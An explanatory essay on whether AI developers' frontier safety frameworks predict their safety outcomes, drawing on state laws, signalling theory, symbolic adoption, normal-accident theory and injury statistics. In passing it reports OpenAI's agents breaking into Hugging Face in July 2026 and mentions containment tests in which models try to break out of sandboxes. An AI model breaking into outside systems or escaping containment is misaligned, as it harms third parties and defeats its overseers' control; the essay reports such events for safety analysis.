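# Whether formal risk-management programmes at AI developers predict their safety outcomes

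## What the programmes are and what it would mean for them to predict safety

A formal risk-management programme is a written, organisation-wide set of procedures for finding, assessing, reducing and overseeing risks, with named people responsible. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on such programmes for decades. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published programmes for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. These documents are usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to have one.

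Those laws rest on an expectation that a developer with a fuller programme will have better safety outcomes. A safety outcome is harm, or an event that could have led to harm, such as an intruder copying a model's files. Following a procedure, such as signing off a risk assessment on time, does not count as one. The expectation combines at least three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

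### What a programme contains

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses long-established risk-management terms to divide a developer's work into four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. It also notes that developers' own frameworks mostly neither cite nor build on the older risk-management literature, so they fit this scheme only roughly.

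Identification is the search for what could go wrong and how. Campos and colleagues want developers to start with risks already described in the literature, add open-ended red teaming (people probe the model for dangers without a fixed list), and then write out scenarios step by step, from something the model can do to the resulting harm. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has a similar provision, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it.

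In analysis and evaluation, the developer decides how much risk is too much and measures how close a model has come to that level. Campos and colleagues start with a risk tolerance, ideally expressed as a probability multiplied by a severity. American aviation, for example, requires catastrophic failures to stay below one per billion flight hours. Nobody can measure a probability like that directly for a new AI model, so the developer picks a measurable stand-in for the risk, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a measure of how well the safeguards work. An if-then rule then requires the safeguards to reach a set threshold if the hacking score passes its own threshold.

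In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes, OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, so capability thresholds were not tied to a stated amount of risk.

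Treatment means choosing, installing and checking countermeasures. For example, OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It contains the models with sandboxes (software enclosures that limit what a model can reach), virtual machines and network barriers, and tests this containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

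Governance determines who makes decisions, who is accountable for them and who can challenge them. Campos and colleagues call for an owner for each risk, board oversight of senior management, and an independent audit function. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, provides for external review of the company's Risk Reports, with sections on the selection of reviewers, their timing and access, and the contents of the review. OpenAI describes a more internal arrangement, in which a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and an advisory group and a board committee "may" look at the company's determinations. The post does not specify how often they do so.

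### Origins, and the laws that now rely on the frameworks

METR put the idea forward in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve included deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so that a weak test would not make a dangerous model look harmless.

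Some of these texts have since changed. Anthropic's policy went from version 1.0 to 3.4 in under three years, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Comparing a developer's programme with its safety record therefore requires knowing which version was in force when an incident happened.

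The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic (2026) still called its framework voluntary when it released version 3.0 in February. But California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with one. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the term covers a company that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. In September 2026 California's governor signed two further laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent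 AI Auditors*.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same size thresholds. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register by that date through a portal the state has already opened. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the responsible state office review the frameworks.

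Illinois went further when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* calls it the first American law to mandate annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. Some provisions start in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have an audit start on January 1, 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must describe whether the developer substantially complied with the framework rules, explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls in detail. The other required items concern the audit's staff, methods, conflicts of interest and signature. The report does not have to count incidents or measure their severity, so a developer could correctly receive a clean audit in the same year as a serious accident.

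The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a companion to the EU AI Act, applies to developers that sign it. Under the text METR quoted in December 2025, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, and at least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached.

Congress could still change the rules in the United States. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would bar states from imposing new risk-transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 one of the bill's sponsors outlined a revision that would preserve more protective state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far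 have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

### Three claims and who needs them

An insurer setting a premium, or a company choosing between AI suppliers, needs to know whether firms with programmes are safer, but the reason hardly matters. If these firms have fewer accidents, the insurer can charge them less, even if the programmes do nothing and careful managers are just more likely to adopt them. The link does have to last, though. Once a law requires every large developer to publish a framework, insurers and buyers can no longer distinguish between large developers by whether they have one.

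A legislator considering a mandate needs evidence that adopting a programme makes a firm safer, which is a stronger claim than that programmes predict safety. A mandate is meant to reach firms that would not adopt a programme on their own. If programmes predict safety only because careful firms tend to adopt them, requiring careless firms to do the same would not reduce their accidents.

Rating bodies grade frameworks on their contents, so they assume that firms with better-written programmes are safer. Evidence that firms with programmes have fewer accidents than firms without them does not settle this, because all of the benefit might come from having any programme, rather than from the extra thresholds and review clauses that earn a higher grade. If a rating body advises developers on how to raise their grades, it also assumes that improving a programme's text will improve the firm's conduct.

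### Selection and treatment effects

Because of selection, either the insurer's claim or the legislator's can be true while the other is false. A selection effect is a difference in safety that existed before anyone adopted the programme, because safer (or less safe) firms are the ones that adopt it. A treatment effect is the change in safety that the programme causes.

Suppose a trade has two groups of firms, and one group adopts a programme at the end of a year. The invented figures below are injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. Hours worked are the exposure, meaning the amount of hazardous activity over which one counts incidents. We divide injuries by exposure because otherwise a large firm would look dangerous merely for being large.

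| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Non-adopters | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Someone who looks only at the year after finds that adopters have three fewer injuries. Two of those three were there already, when nobody had a programme, and that is the selection effect. The adopters then improved by two, but the non-adopters improved by one with no programme at all; perhaps the whole trade bought better machines. If the adopters would have shared in that improvement anyway, the programme accounts for the one injury that remains:

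(4 − 7) = (6 − 8) + [(4 − 6) − (7 − 8)], or −3 = −2 + (−1).

The insurer can use the figure of three, but a legislator who used it to forecast the effect of a mandate would overstate that effect threefold.

Selection can also make a programme look less effective than it is. If the adopters instead start at ten injuries and fall to eight, and the non-adopters' figures stay as before, the programme has done just as much good, but the adopters still look worse, with eight injuries against seven. This happens when firms adopt safety measures because their record is bad. OpenAI, for example, restructured its research systems to contain its models in response to the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a crude comparison of programmes with accident records, such additions would make fuller programmes look less safe.

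Researchers have to estimate the treatment effect because nobody can observe what the adopters' safety record would have been without the programmes. They mostly use one of three designs.

A matched comparison pairs each adopter with a non-adopter that is similar in measured traits such as size, line of business and past injuries. This removes selection bias from those traits but not from traits the researcher could not measure, especially how seriously managers already took safety. Good matches are hard to find among AI developers. An undated edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counted eleven published frameworks compared with twelve in December 2025, listed Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI among the companies that had made the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework. These companies differ from OpenAI or Google DeepMind in much more than whether they have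 published one.

The table's calculation is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. This removes any fixed gap between the groups, but the result is misleading if their outcomes were already changing at different rates, or if the adopters acted after one unusually bad year and would have recovered anyway. A comparison that used the start of California's law in 2026 as the adoption date would mostly test the move from a voluntary framework to a binding one, because the best-known developers had already published frameworks by then.

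An instrumental variable changes the chance that a firm adopts a programme but affects safety only through adoption. Suppose a state pays the programme's cost for firms chosen by lottery. If 60% of winners and 20% of losers adopt it, and winners average 0.4 fewer injuries, dividing 0.4 by the 40-point difference in adoption gives one fewer injury per firm that adopted because of the payment. If winners also spent the money on machine guards, this estimate would wrongly include the guards' effect. No state has run such a lottery among frontier developers. The closest substitute is the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, which separates firms with a duty from slightly smaller firms without one. But revenue can affect safety in other ways, and the comparison needs many firms close to the threshold, whereas METR found only twelve published frameworks in the industry.

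## Why a programme might go with safer conduct, and why it might not

The simplest reason to expect a programme to make a firm safer is that people follow it. An engineer following a procedure looks for a hazard and finds one, and a manager pays to have it fixed. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, wrote that organisation theorists of their day usually assumed organisations ran this way, according to their formal blueprints. They doubted it, because field researchers kept finding that people broke rules and didn't carry out decisions.

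If the assumption holds for AI developers, a developer's incidents per agent run should fall after it adopts a programme, compared with those of similar developers that have none. The fall should also be mainly in incidents involving the hazards the programme covers. A framework for cyberattacks and biological weapons has no obvious way to reduce billing errors, so if those fell just as much, better general management would be the likelier cause.

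### What adoption reveals about a firm

Firms with programmes can also be safer even if the programmes do nothing. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how education can similarly go with ability without raising it, when employers cannot observe an applicant's ability before hiring. He used "signals" for traits an applicant can change, such as education, and "indices" for traits an applicant cannot change. A safety programme is a signal, since any firm can adopt one, while a past accident record is an index.

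In Spence's example, half of the workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2, and education doesn't change what either group produces. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level y\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't study if 2 − y\* < 1, which means y\* is above 1. The more productive workers study if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly.

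A programme can distinguish safe firms from unsafe ones only if it is harder for unsafe firms to adopt. A firm that already tracks its hazards mostly has to write down what it does, while a careless firm has to build the tracking or risk failing an audit. Similarly, a promise to halt development at some level of capability is harder on a developer that expects to reach that level without safeguards, provided someone would notice a breach. But publishing a document takes both kinds of firm about the same effort.

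Spence also showed what happens when the requirement is too easy. Suppose the employer pays 1.5 to workers who reach education level 0.4 and 1 to those who do not. After the cost of studying, the less productive workers would keep 1.1 and the more productive 1.3, so everybody studies. The employer then cannot use education to tell the two groups apart, but no worker would gain by dropping out. Safety programmes could end up the same way, with every firm paying for one and buyers unable to tell from them which firms are safer.

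Real cases probably fall between perfect separation and none. Take 100 firms, 50 of them safe, and suppose that 80% of the safe firms and 40% of the unsafe ones adopt a programme. That gives 40 safe adopters and 20 unsafe ones, so the probability that an adopter is safe is 40/60, or 67%, up from 50% before anyone looked. If 75% of the unsafe firms adopt, there are 37.5 of them on average, and the probability is 40/77.5, or about 52%. In general, where p is the share of firms that are safe, a the share of safe firms that adopt and b the share of unsafe firms that adopt:

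P(safe, given adoption) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

In the 40% case, 10 of the firms without a programme are safe and 30 are unsafe, so a firm without one has only a 25% chance of being safe. An insurer in that case learns more from finding that a firm has no programme than from finding that it has one.

If signalling explains the link, the link is entirely a selection effect. Spence's model also poses a problem for grading frameworks by their fullness, because raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts workers no better and only makes the more productive ones get more education. Spence also noted that if education raises productivity a lot for its cost, everyone may invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Similarly, a cheap programme that greatly improved safety could spread to every firm, and it would then no longer predict which firms are safer.

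Spence's signalling model fits AI developers imperfectly. In it, employers discover a worker's ability after hiring and correct their beliefs, whereas buyers of AI models could be wrong about programmes for years if severe accidents are rare. Spence also assumed that there are many applicants, who enter the market too rarely to care about a reputation for honest signalling. There are few frontier developers, and they release models repeatedly. A developer caught breaking its framework may be trusted less at its next release, so even a framework that is easy to produce could carry some information.

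Buyers also differ in how much they can find out for themselves. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) adds better-informed employers to Spence's model, and some able workers then skip the education and take jobs with employers who can recognise their ability. By analogy, a safe supplier whose customers inspect its operations might not bother with a programme, which would weaken the link between programmes and safety.

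### Programmes for an outside audience

Meyer and Rowan explain formal structure as a way for organisations to gain legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion establish certain departments and procedures as proper, and organisations adopt them to avoid looking negligent. Safety and pollution programmes are among their examples. An organisation that conforms gains support and is more likely to survive, whether or not the procedures work.

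General rules often fit specific work badly, and enforcing them strictly would keep exposing the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations avoid this by decoupling, which means letting daily work differ from the formal structure. Organisations do this by delegating to professionals, keeping goals vague and not collecting figures on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, a hospital treats patients but tries to ignore its cure rate. An AI developer could similarly report how many evaluations it ran but not how many incidents it had. Adopting a programme for appearance, with little change in daily work, is called symbolic adoption.

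If this happens, firms in an industry will have similar documents but very different practices, and the documents will not predict accidents. Firms will adopt programmes when laws or customers demand them, rather than when the work becomes more dangerous. Meyer and Rowan also expected more decoupling where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can evaluate a school's teaching. Frontier safety looks more like teaching, since it is hard to measure how far a framework has lowered the chance of a biological attack. Researchers have since tested for symbolic adoption in the chemical industry, where more of the harm is measurable.

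Meyer and Rowan described formal structure as "myth and ceremony", but their view was less cynical than that phrase suggests. They thought that people who publicly commit to a structure may also work hard behind the scenes to keep things running, and they took no position on whether organisations whose practice is decoupled from their formal structure are less effective overall. A programme adopted for show might also start to affect practice later, for example if the safety officer hired to run it begins insisting on the procedures. A study that ended one year after adoption would miss any change that came after that.

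Michael Power, who studies accounting, gave reasons to doubt that outside checks limit symbolic adoption as they should. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he distinguished primary risks, such as serious errors in a company's accounts, from secondary risks, such as the auditor being sued or disgraced over those errors. He argued that auditors, firms and governments were putting more and more of their effort into secondary risks. Auditors worried about liability have tended to give opinions on management's processes and to hesitate to say publicly whether the controls are effective. The Illinois audit duty allows this, since it does not require a count of incidents.

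Power also observed that regulators inspect a firm less if they think its control systems are good, which makes convincing paperwork valuable to the firm even when it prevents nothing. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009) he extended the criticism to enterprise risk management, in which executives and the board oversee all of a firm's risks through one system. He thought this system followed "the logic of the audit trail" and failed to address how risks connect, so the security it gave was limited at best and illusory at worst.

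There is a good objection to Power's argument, part of which he raised himself. Damage to reputation is a primary risk for a company whose main asset is its name. If the company can keep its reputation only by avoiding accidents, a manager who cares only about reputation will still try to prevent them. Protecting the firm therefore takes much the same work as protecting the public when outsiders can see the accidents. Otherwise, hiding an incident may be cheaper than preventing one. Power's lecture also contains no accident counts. It draws on regulatory trends, well-known corporate crises and a look through old accountancy magazines that he called "impressionistic".

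### Safety paperwork and safety work

A programme could even make a firm less safe by taking up the time of people who would otherwise deal with hazards. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguished safety work, which is what an organisation does to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. They argued that safety work is "primarily a performance" and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose.

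Safety work has been divided into four types, listed in a critical blog post, *Smoke Screen Safety*: social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself. The blogger objects that safety is about helping people tackle risk, not about any of these. But the types are useful for seeing how safety professionals spend their time. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organisations. Many could not say what a given task was meant to achieve.

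Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week and a new programme requires it to spend 30 of them on forms. If an hour spent on hazards prevents more harm than an hour spent on forms, accidents will rise even though the team complies fully. This is worse than symbolic adoption, which merely fails to improve safety.

The ethnography supports the first half of this argument, about how professionals spend their time, but it cannot show that injuries would have fallen if they had spent it differently. Rae and Provan accept that safety work may help to prevent injuries, and people sometimes get the money to remove a hazard because it was recorded in writing. Displacement also depends on the number of hours being fixed, but a developer facing a new law might hire more people. The question matters to regulators too. Comcare, Australia's federal work-safety regulator, held a session with Provan and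 Rae, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, about what evidence inspectors rely on when they try to protect frontline workers indirectly, by regulating management systems.

### Whether organisation can prevent major accidents

Even a firm that sincerely follows a good programme might not be able to prevent its worst accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that small failures will eventually combine into a disaster in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't step in before a fault spreads. Perrow called such accidents normal because they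 come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

Perrow's best argument against an organisational remedy is that an organisation can't both let operators improvise and keep them under strict central control. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise because nobody can write a rule for a failure that nobody foresaw, while a tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time for discussion. He also didn't think more safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact unexpectedly.

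A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts answered Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to manage what he thought impossible, among them US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. This work led to high-reliability theory. On the carriers, officers ran routine work through the ranks, but when the pace rose, decisions went to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Karl Weick, a psychologist of organisations, explained in 1987 how long training and a shared culture could overcome the problem of authority by giving people the same assumptions, so that they can act separately and still act consistently. The group also saw redundancy as a protection, with several people watching for the same error.

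Perrow's defenders reply, with good reason, that the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the practices produced the records or whether organisations with the same practices also have disasters. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the control of American nuclear weapons, which seemed to have an excellent record, and found a history of close calls. High-reliability theorists can answer that they never promised to abolish accidents and that people caught these errors in time. They can also complain that Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a supporter can count every disaster as confirmation and dismiss every decade without one as too short.

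Both sides give reasons to expect little from the text of a programme. Perrow argues that the technology limits what any programme can do. For the Berkeley group, protection comes from training, reporting one's own mistakes and letting junior people stop the work, and a programme can include all of these on paper without anyone doing them. Perrow's argument would lead one to worry about how OpenAI's layers of containment interact, while a high-reliability theorist would want to know how the teams that test the layers work and whether anyone acts on what they find.

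Both theories are consistent with ordinary management preventing ordinary accidents, such as falls. A firm could therefore have few injuries because of its programme and still be as likely as any other firm to have an explosion.

| Theory | Pattern to expect | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People follow the programme and it works | Safety improves after adoption, mainly in the hazards covered | Staff follow the procedures, but adopters improve no more than similar non-adopters |
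| Signalling (Spence) | Adopters were safer before adoption, if the programme costs unsafe firms more | The programme costs unsafe firms more, yet adopters were no safer beforehand |
| Symbolic adoption (Meyer and Rowan) | Similar documents, varied practice, no gain in safety | Daily work and safety improve after adoption, even where outsiders cannot judge results |
| Defensive risk management (Power) | Effort goes into records and limiting blame | Firms fix and disclose hidden hazards even when this exposes them to blame |
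| Displacement of safety work | Paperwork grows, time spent on hazards shrinks and harm rises | Paperwork grows and harm falls, with no extra staff |
| Normal accidents (Perrow) | Major accidents continue in complex, tightly coupled systems, however good the organisation | Well-run organisations avoid them almost entirely over very large exposure |
| High reliability (La Porte, Roberts, Weick) | Practices such as letting junior staff stop work go with fewer major accidents | With the same technology and exposure, organisations with these practices have as many |

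## How safety outcomes are measured

Testing any of these theories takes a count of harm that is comparable between firms. American industry mostly uses the recordable incident rate. A work injury or illness is recordable if it makes someone lose consciousness, needs medical treatment beyond first aid, or leads to days off, restricted work or a transfer to another job. The rate is:

recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked.

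Companies use this rate, roughly the yearly injuries per hundred full-time employees, to choose contractors, judge managers and compare themselves with competitors. It can also affect what they pay for insurance.

### How much of the rate is chance

A firm with two incidents in 1,000,000 hours has a rate of 2 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.4 per 200,000 hours. But with so few incidents, the same firm with the same hazards could easily have had none or four. Statisticians usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, which suits rare, independent events. If the firm's long-run average is m incidents per million hours, the chance of exactly k incidents in a million hours is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!.

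The 95% confidence interval covers the averages that are reasonably compatible with a count of two. If the average were 0.24, the lower end, two or more incidents would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were 7.22, the upper end, two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Multiplying both by 0.2 converts them to rates of about 0.05 and 1.4. The firm's long-run injury rate could therefore be excellent or up to thirty times as high.

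Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, argued that this problem rules out most of the ways companies use the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). In one of their examples, a firm with 7 incidents in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, nearly twice the rate of 0.8 at a firm with 24 incidents in 6,000,000 hours. They calculated intervals of 0.69 to 2.95 for the first firm and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second, and concluded that nobody can tell the two records apart. They reasoned that the second interval lies entirely inside the first, but the two only partly overlap. Their conclusion still holds, because if both firms had the same true rate, the smaller one would have at least seven of the 31 incidents about 13% of the time.

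They also calculated that a firm needs about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 people, to estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

For the second half of the study, ten construction firms supplied monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The researchers fitted several statistical models to each firm's history, kept the best one and tested how well it predicted later recordable injury rates. It predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so they called the rate "96-98% random". Reasonable predictions needed at least 100 months of data. The researchers found no discernible association between a firm's recordable injury rate and its deaths.

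The report puts the total at 3.26 trillion hours, which would mean that ten firms employed about 109 million full-time workers. "Trillion" may be a misprint for "billion", but *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) repeats "more than 3 trillion".

Firms can also have different underlying injury rates even when their monthly rates can't be predicted. If two firms each work 100,000 hours a month, with true rates of 1 and 2 injuries per 200,000 hours, the first will average half an injury a month and the second will average one. Both will have many months with no injuries, so nobody could predict either firm's injuries month by month. Over ten years, though, the first should have about 60 injuries and the second about 120, which fits the finding that prediction becomes possible after 100 months.

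The result on deaths is weaker than it sounds, because deaths are so rare. A later study of 31 firms by some of the same researchers recorded 4 deaths in 361 million hours. At that rate, even 3.26 billion hours would include only about 36 deaths, too few to rule out a moderate link with injuries. The report gives no interval for the result on deaths.

The later *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) also found the recordable rate more informative than "almost entirely random" suggests. It tested the alternative measure proposed by Oguz Erkal and Hallowell. For this measure, an observer visits a work site, lists the hazards with more than 1,500 joules of energy (roughly a 77-kilogram person falling two metres), and records what share of them have a safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake. In their example of a crane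 lifting a shelter over a pipe, five of the nine hazards had such a safeguard, for a score of 56%.

Observers scored utility and construction firms this way over three months in 2024. Bayona and colleagues found that firms with worse injury records tended to have fewer safeguards in place. After allowing for the type of company, each additional recordable injury per 200,000 hours in the previous 18 months was associated with a score about four points lower. Each extra point on the score was associated with about 3% fewer serious or fatal injuries over the next four months.

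This second result is fragile. The firms were volunteers, the interval runs from almost no reduction to about 6%, and injuries that led to a job transfer or restricted work rose with the score instead of falling. The full 22 months included 106 serious or fatal injuries, so if they were evenly spread, only about 19 happened in the four months the score was supposed to predict.

Studies that pool many firms can still use the recordable rate, even though it's a poor way to compare two contractors. If 1,000 firms with a programme and 1,000 without each worked a million hours, with true rates of 0.9 and 1.0, the two groups should have about 4,500 and 5,000 incidents. Poisson variation would typically shift that gap of 500 by about 100, so the difference would stand out. Real firms also differ in their underlying risk, which adds noise, but a large enough sample can overcome that too. Hallowell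 and colleagues advise against using the rate to judge any safety measure, which is good advice for one company comparing its own figures from year to year but goes too far for a study of thousands of firms.

### Everyday injuries and major accidents

A precise injury rate might still be a poor guide to explosions and toxic releases. Some safety managers believe that a careful firm is careful about everything, so a firm that prevents falls and cuts will also tend to run its chemical processes safely. The disaster researcher Andrew Hopkins and others have warned that firms concentrate on what they measure and can become complacent about other risks, as an expert panel found at BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery.

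Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, tested this with records from two American agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency required facilities that stored large amounts of any of 140 dangerous chemicals to report their accidents from the previous five years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration surveyed workplaces for injuries and illnesses. The researchers matched the two sets of records by name and address, which gave them 1,086 facilities for 1996–2000.

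They looked at two kinds of chemical accident: those that injured someone, and those that killed someone, damaged the environment, made people evacuate or shelter indoors, or caused at least $100,000 of property damage. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real link. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

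| Accident at the facility | Facilities with one | Everyday injuries per 100 full-time workers a year: with an accident / without | p, unadjusted | p, adjusted for hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 95 | 3.36 / 3.42 | 0.057 | 0.14 |
| Death, major damage, evacuation, sheltering or environmental damage | 53 | 2.62 / 3.46 | 0.039 | 0.091 |

Before adjustment, the facilities with the more serious accidents had 24% fewer everyday injuries, because different kinds of plant have different dangers. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries but far more material that can explode or leak.

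Elliott and colleagues built a measure of hazard. For each chemical, they divided the largest amount on site by its reporting threshold and took the base-2 logarithm, then added up the results across all chemicals. A plant holding one chemical at four times its threshold and another at eight times scores 2 + 3 = 5, and doubling the stock of either adds one point. Plants with higher hazard scores tended to have lower injury rates (a correlation of −0.44).

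Among plants with similar hazard scores, the apparent link between more injuries and fewer accidents disappeared, and there was no statistically significant link in either direction. There was a hint that plants with injury rates above 10 per 100 workers also had more chemical accidents that hurt people. The same hint appeared among food manufacturers and chemical manufacturers separately, but neither result was close to statistically significant. The study concluded that a low injury rate gives no assurance about major accidents, and found only limited support for treating a high rate as a warning.

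The study had little power to find a link if one exists. Only 53 facilities had an accident of the more serious kind, and only about three of the 1,086 had a fatal one. The researchers also could match only 922 of the 3,201 facilities that should have been in both sets of records, although the matched facilities closely resembled the others in hazard and accidents. The study does establish that a programme which reduces injuries does not necessarily reduce explosions. It also shows that leaving hazard out of a comparison can reverse the apparent direction of a relationship.

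Researchers have found it easier to link safety management to everyday injuries than to major accidents. Elliott and colleagues cite a survey of safety management at one company, in which the scores of 12 facilities closely tracked their average injury rates over three years. Twelve facilities would be too few to do the same for major accidents, since most would have had none.

### Injuries that nobody records

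A larger study reduces chance errors but not errors from missing records. Firms have reasons to leave injuries out, because a low injury rate wins contracts and may earn managers a bonus. Bayona and colleagues note that injury counts are especially prone to under-reporting when a company ties rewards to them.

A simple formula shows how this can mislead:

recorded incidents = exposure × true incident rate × share of incidents recorded.

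Suppose a firm has 10 recordable injuries a year and records half of them. It adopts a programme that cuts injuries to 7 and raises the share recorded to 90%. Recorded injuries rise from 5 to 6.3, so the programme looks harmful even though it prevented three in ten injuries. A programme that pays a bonus for low injury counts could instead leave the true number at 10 but cut the recorded share from 50% to 30%, which would look like a 40% reduction in injuries.

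The first of these may have happened in the construction study. Firms with better pre-work safety briefings reported a higher number of serious injuries over the next four months, by about 7% for each extra point of briefing quality. Bayona and colleagues suggest that firms with more formal briefings may report serious injuries more fully. That is plausible, but they had no separate record of injuries to check it against, so they could not rule out a real increase.

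A second record makes it possible to estimate how many injuries the first one missed. If an employer's log has 40 injuries, insurance claims show 20, and 10 appear in both, the log contains half of the injuries in the claims. If it also contains half of all injuries, the total is 40 / 0.5 = 80. The method assumes that being in one record doesn't make an injury more likely to be in the other. Severe injuries tend to appear in both, which makes the log look more complete than it is and the estimate too low.

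Another approach is to count only events that are hard to hide. Elliott and colleagues set their $100,000 threshold because they expected facilities to report minor damage inconsistently. Deaths are even harder to leave out, but they are rare. There were only 4 across all 31 firms in the construction study, and the 95% interval for that count is about 1.1 to 10.2.

### What people count at AI developers

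AI has no equivalent of the recordable rate. Researchers comparing developers have to choose from several measures that cover different things, and none includes the exposure figure needed to turn a count into a rate of real-world harm.

| Measure | What it counts | Who supplies it | Missing exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident database | Harms and near misses that someone noticed and submitted | Volunteers and outside groups, mostly | How much people used each model |
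| Developer's misuse report | Cases the developer caught and chose to describe | The developer | All attempts at misuse, including those it missed |
| Legally required report | Events that fit a statutory definition | The developer, sometimes the public | Use of the model inside and outside the company |
| Safety benchmark | Unsafe answers to a fixed set of prompts | The developer or an outside tester | How often real users send such prompts |
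| Test of resistance to misuse | Successful attempts to get round safeguards | Testers posing as attackers | The number, skill and persistence of real attackers |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes three prominent incident databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. All three take submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and Wei and Heim found that none of the three has much support from industry or government. The databases also often lack the information engineers would need to learn from an incident.

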